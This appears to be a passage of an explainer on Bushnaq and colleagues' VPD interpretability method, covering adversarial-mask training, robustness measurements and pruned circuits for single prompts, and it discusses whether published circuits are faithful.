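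Random sampling will effectively never find this mask, because the chance that a single draw puts all 1,000 sources within 0.1 of their worst values is 1 in $10^{1000}$. A random mask typically gives an error of about 0.09. With $n$ such pieces, the worst squared error is $3n$ times the expected one, so random masks can miss larger failures in larger decompositions.

Training on random masks does almost nothing to fix this. In the example, the slope of the expected squared error with respect to each importance is about −0.000017, too small to outweigh even a weak penalty. Under the worst mask, the slope for each removed piece is −0.1, about 6,000 times as large.

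Bushnaq and colleagues found this problem when they moved from toy networks to language models. When they trained only on random masks, they could afterwards find permitted masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. VPD's advantage over an otherwise identical run trained without worst-case masks was largest when the sources were small, which removed the unimportant pieces almost entirely. Independent random masks hardly ever do this.

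### Searching for the worst mask

VPD adds an adversarial reconstruction loss, which measures the same difference in outputs as the stochastic loss. But instead of drawing the sources at random, a second optimiser, the adversary, adjusts them to make the difference as large as possible. It can use gradient ascent because the mask $m=g+(1-g)r$ has a simple slope with respect to the source:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial r}=1-g$$

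The earlier piece had an importance of 0.2 and a source of 0.5, and the slope of the loss with respect to its mask was −3. The slope with respect to the source is $0.8\times(-3)=-2.4$, so lowering the source increases the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the source falls to 0.26 and then, if the slope stays the same, to 0.02. The next step would take it to −0.22, so VPD clamps it to 0. The mask is then 0.2, the lowest value possible with this importance.

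The adversary can't change the mask of a piece with an importance of 1, but it can freely choose the masks of pieces with an importance of 0, including the delta-components.

VPD then trains the subcomponents and the importance function to reduce the loss under the masks the adversary finds. Raising a subcomponent's importance narrows the range of masks the adversary can choose, while changing the subcomponents can make the unimportant ones less harmful. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the search as a stress test of both the subcomponents and the choice of important ones.

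When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same sources for every text in a batch. An adversary with separate sources for each text could exploit that text's accidental features. The researchers are more interested in masks that do damage on many texts, because these indicate a systematic fault in the decomposition.

The example with 1,000 pieces shows why this helps. If each piece has the same sign on every text, a single mask gives a squared error of 25 on every text. If the signs are instead random for each text, a mask that gives an error of 25 on one text gives only about 0.025 on each of the others, so its average over 128 texts is about 0.22. A mask chosen as a compromise between the texts would have only a somewhat higher average error.

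Optimising new sources from scratch on every training batch would be expensive, so during training VPD keeps them from one batch to the next. It has a separate source for every piece at each of the 512 positions in each of the batch's 64 texts, or about 1.3 billion sources in total. For each new batch, it does the following:

1. Start with the sources left over from the previous batch.
2. Run the masked network and update the sources to increase the loss, then do this once more.
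3. Run the masked network again. Use the gradients to update the sources a third time, and to update the subcomponents and the importance function in the direction that lowers the loss.

As with the stochastic loss, only a random selection of the matrices is masked each time. The texts in a batch don't share sources here, but each source is applied to a new text at every step. The learning rate for the sources is 0.01, so a source typically needs about 30 batches to cross its whole range and can't adapt much to any one text.

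VPD still trains on random masks as well as worst-case ones, and weights the two losses equally. Bushnaq and colleagues say the random-mask loss mainly keeps training from stalling early on. It also keeps training from concentrating on the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones.

Keeping the sources might trap them during training at a local maximum, where small changes no longer increase the loss although much worse masks exist elsewhere. The adversarial loss would then be misleadingly low, so evaluation starts with fresh sources and uses more steps per batch. At the end of training, the KL-divergence from the target model was 0.24 under random masks and 0.57 under the persistent adversarial ones. It reached 0.93 under the fresh adversary in evaluation, so the training loss did understate how much damage was possible.

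### How robust is VPD's decomposition?

Bushnaq and colleagues also measured the effect of giving the adversary more time. They used a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each, with sources shared across the batch.

| Adversarial steps | KL-divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model does worse than a uniform guess. This happens even though the adversary can only weaken or remove what the importance function allows.

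At 20 steps the damage is much milder. Bushnaq and colleagues generated text with these masks and found that it wasn't entirely nonsensical. They describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and "clearly not at all robust" to 160 or more.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand an unlimited search, because the adversary could exploit harmless noise. But 128 texts share the same masks in this test, so noise specific to one text probably can't explain all of the damage. The adversary can adjust tens of thousands of pieces, so it may still have partly adapted the masks to this batch. Applying the same masks to new texts would test this. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robust decompositions are possible.

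### "The princess lost her crown"

The importances that VPD normally learns cover the whole output, so even a short prompt can involve hundreds of subcomponents. To find the ones behind a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues use what they call pruning, in which they freeze the subcomponents and learn new importances for one prompt.

One prompt is "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Pruning starts from the ordinary importances and lowers as many as it can while keeping the probability of "her" high. Pieces that were already unimportant on the prompt stay unimportant.

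With the subcomponents frozen, pruning has far fewer ways to produce a misleading result, so one might expect the choice of masks not to matter. In fact it made a large difference:

- With each mask set to the importance itself, 6 pieces remained.
- With random masks, 14 remained.
- With a mixture of random and adversarial masks, 150 remained.

With only one prompt, an adversary can't share its sources across many texts. Bushnaq and colleagues instead let it control only the pieces that were important on this prompt before pruning, and drew the masks for the other pieces at random. This should remove much of the noise from inactive pieces. They then tested the smallest and largest sets under all three kinds of masks.

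| Masks in the test | Probability of "her" with 6 pieces | Probability of "her" with 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to importance | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Under random masks, the six pieces look even better than when they act alone. But four steps of adversarial optimisation reduce the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. The set of 14 fails in the same way, so pruning with random masks didn't solve the problem.

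The six pieces form two pathways. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", through the first layer's MLP and the last layer's attention. The other two are in the third layer's MLP. One is the verb detector from the earlier "like" example, which here detects "lost", and the other promotes object pronouns.

These pathways also stand out among the 150 pieces, and removing the last piece of the first pathway from the target model changes its top prediction to "his". Pruning has therefore found pieces that the target model uses, but it doesn't follow that the others don't matter.

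Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six pieces are enough to promote "her", but not to suppress other pathways that would predict something else. Suppose the six pieces give "her" a lead of 2 over "his", which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 if these are the only two options, and the other pieces make our 1,000 small contributions to that lead. Random masks on the other pieces typically change the lead by only about 0.09, but the worst mask lowers it to −3 and the probability of "her" to 0.05.

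Pruning without an adversary can also exploit unusual combinations of masks, but in the opposite direction. If the remaining pieces mostly make other words more likely, removing them all makes "her" more likely than in the target model.

Bushnaq and colleagues see these high probabilities as further evidence that small graphs are unfaithful, since the graphs often outperform the model they are supposed to explain. But under the same masks, the set of 150 gives "her" a probability of 1.000, which is even further from 0.586. In both cases, pruning rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the target model. Their method also allows a loss that compares the whole distribution at this position with the target's, which would remove this incentive.

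The difference in size is partly due to the penalty on importance, which had a coefficient of 1.0 in the run that kept six pieces but only 0.09 in the run that kept 150. A stronger penalty leaves fewer pieces whatever the masks are, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the adversary. This doesn't affect the finding that the six pieces fail under adversarial masks.

The set of 150 may still be incomplete. Under adversarial masks, it gives "her" a probability of 0.443, below the target's 0.586, and this test used only four steps. The full decomposition broke down quickly with more steps, so a longer search would probably lower the probability further here too.

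Results on related prompts suggest that the small graphs are useful summaries. When "lady" replaces "princess", the same six pieces at the same positions still predict "her" with probability 0.895. Under random masks, however, the probability falls to 0.275, so random masks can reveal some of the weakness after only a slight change of prompt.

For "The prince lost his crown", pruning again left six pieces without an adversary and 160 with one. Of the 150 pieces for the princess, 95 are also among these 160, at the same positions. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with the prince's six pieces, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the male pronoun may be the default unless something contradicts it.

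### Closing a bracket

The second case is the prompt "< u , v >", where the target model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Pruning with adversarial masks left 158 pieces, compared with 14 when the masks equalled the importances. The smaller set predicts the bracket on its own but fails completely under adversarial masks. The penalty coefficients were 0.05 and 0.1, so the sizes can be compared much more fairly here than for the princess prompt.

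Bushnaq and colleagues also removed some of the pieces from the target model, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of masks. Removing the second layer's attention output pieces at the position of "v" lowered the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. They then removed the same pieces from the set of 158. With the masks equal to the importances, the probability stayed at about 1, as if the pieces were useless. Under adversarial masks it fell to 0.021, much closer to the target model's 0.015.

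This is better evidence for adversarial masks than the size of the graphs is, because it compares both tests with an ordinary ablation. The main pathways in the set of 14 also bypass the second layer's attention, so someone who read only the smaller graph could easily miss that attention's role.

Some of the drop in the target model might come from general damage. After the removal, its top prediction was the end-of-text marker, with a probability of only 0.056. Removing the third layer's attention output pieces had a more specific effect. The probability of the angle bracket fell to 0.02, while that of a closing parenthesis rose from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model could still predict a bracket but not the right kind.

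### Are published circuits unfaithful?

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects any method that searches for a small subnetwork with masks but no adversary, which they say includes a large fraction of the research on circuits. Masks in earlier work usually serve directly as ablations, so training doesn't test what happens when the removed parts are partly restored.

Their cases show that the problem is real, but they come from individual prompts in one small model. Many published circuits are supposed to work on a whole set of prompts, which makes it harder for the search to exploit quirks of a single prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary share its sources across a batch for the same reason. A circuit for a whole task could still be unfaithful, but we can't infer how often from three short prompts.

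It also depends on what the researchers claim. The claim "These parts are enough to produce this output when the others have fixed replacement values" is about one setting of the network, and it is true of the six pieces for "her". The claim "The other parts play no role in producing this output" is much stronger, and adversarial masks show that it is false for the six pieces.

Circuit researchers had already noticed that their results depend heavily on the replacement values. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that scores for circuits are very sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how one ablates the rest of the model. They conclude that the ablation method partly determines the task a circuit has to perform.

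The discussion under a LessWrong post with the same title gives an example from the earlier task of naming the person who receives something. If we replace activations with zero, the circuit has to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. If we replace them with their average over similar sentences, the replacements already contain the information that the output should be a name, so the circuit only needs the mechanism that selects the right one. Both circuits can be correct because the two replacements test different things.

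Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces a part with the constant that does the least harm, which measures how well the model can perform without that part's information about the input. VPD looks for the masks that do the most harm, because it is meant to show that the unimportant pieces can be in any state. A model could therefore perform well with a part set to its best constant and still fail when that part is masked in the worst way.

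Circuit researchers often check a result by repeating the experiment with another kind of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. This guards against a result that depends on one baseline, but it tests only two of the possible settings.

Other work on circuits gives Bushnaq and colleagues some support. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are zero, then pruned them to find circuits for narrow tasks. They acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. Under this standard, if a circuit is supposed to depend only on whether a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, then changing the activation to any other value it normally takes above that threshold shouldn't affect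 performance.

Gao and colleagues also found that activation patching, which swaps in values from another input, made good scores easier to achieve but gave less satisfying circuits. They preferred mean ablation because it gave much more complete circuits. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the models' true computations.

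A circuit can also outperform its model by a wide margin, as the six pieces did. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences whose beginnings can mislead the reader about their structure. For one type, a circuit scored 3.48, where 1 means that it matches the full model, because it favoured one continuation over the other far more strongly than the model did. Such a high score is a warning sign that the circuit must have left out something that weakens this preference in the full model.

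Even methods that don't prune with masks can match a model's output while misrepresenting how it works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy network that computes a known logical function in several steps. The transcoders reproduced the network's behaviour, but they could replace those steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

### How much robustness is enough?

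Random masks may be too lenient, but requiring a decomposition to survive every permitted mask can reject good decompositions of networks in superposition. In these networks, inactive circuits add a little interference. This noise has no consistent direction, so most of it cancels and the output stays correct.

We would normally call these circuits unimportant. But an adversary free to choose any mask could remove the circuits whose noise is negative and keep those whose noise is positive. The 1,000 pieces at the start of this section could be this kind of noise, and the worst mask would still give a squared error of 25. To pass the test, the decomposition would have to count inactive circuits as important, so the list of important pieces would no longer be short.

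Interference also occurs outside toy models. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread measures how each effective connection between features in a trained transformer affects the training loss. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, which suggests that a large share of the connections contributes very little to predictions. The experiment removed these connections together, so it doesn't show that they are harmless in every combination.

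Training networks without this kind of interference could avoid the problem. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the lack of interference is the main advantage of models with mostly zero weights, though training them takes a lot of compute. If the circuits found in such models are still unfaithful, interference can't be the only reason pruning goes wrong.

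Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that how much robustness we require should depend on how we want to use the decomposition. Suppose we want a model to forget some biology, so we remove the pieces that are important on biology texts and nowhere else. The model should behave as before on other subjects. The set of pieces we remove is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text, and if it did, the edit would do damage only on that text. But if the decomposition has a systematic fault, the edit could do damage on many texts.

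This is a reasonable standard for edits that people choose by hand. It is less reassuring when an optimiser chooses them, because an optimiser can find combinations we would never encounter by chance. This happens when we prune for "her" without an adversary.

Combining explanations of different inputs by taking the union of their important pieces also requires robustness. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this, or how much robustness would be needed. We can't tell from a divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps, because the adversary doesn't search for the masks that such unions produce.

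They propose directing the adversary towards the sums of pieces that are important on other texts in the same batch. The test would then be much closer to the combinations that matter for joining explanations. A simpler first step would be to run each text with its own important pieces plus those from a growing number of other texts, and measure how quickly the output changes.
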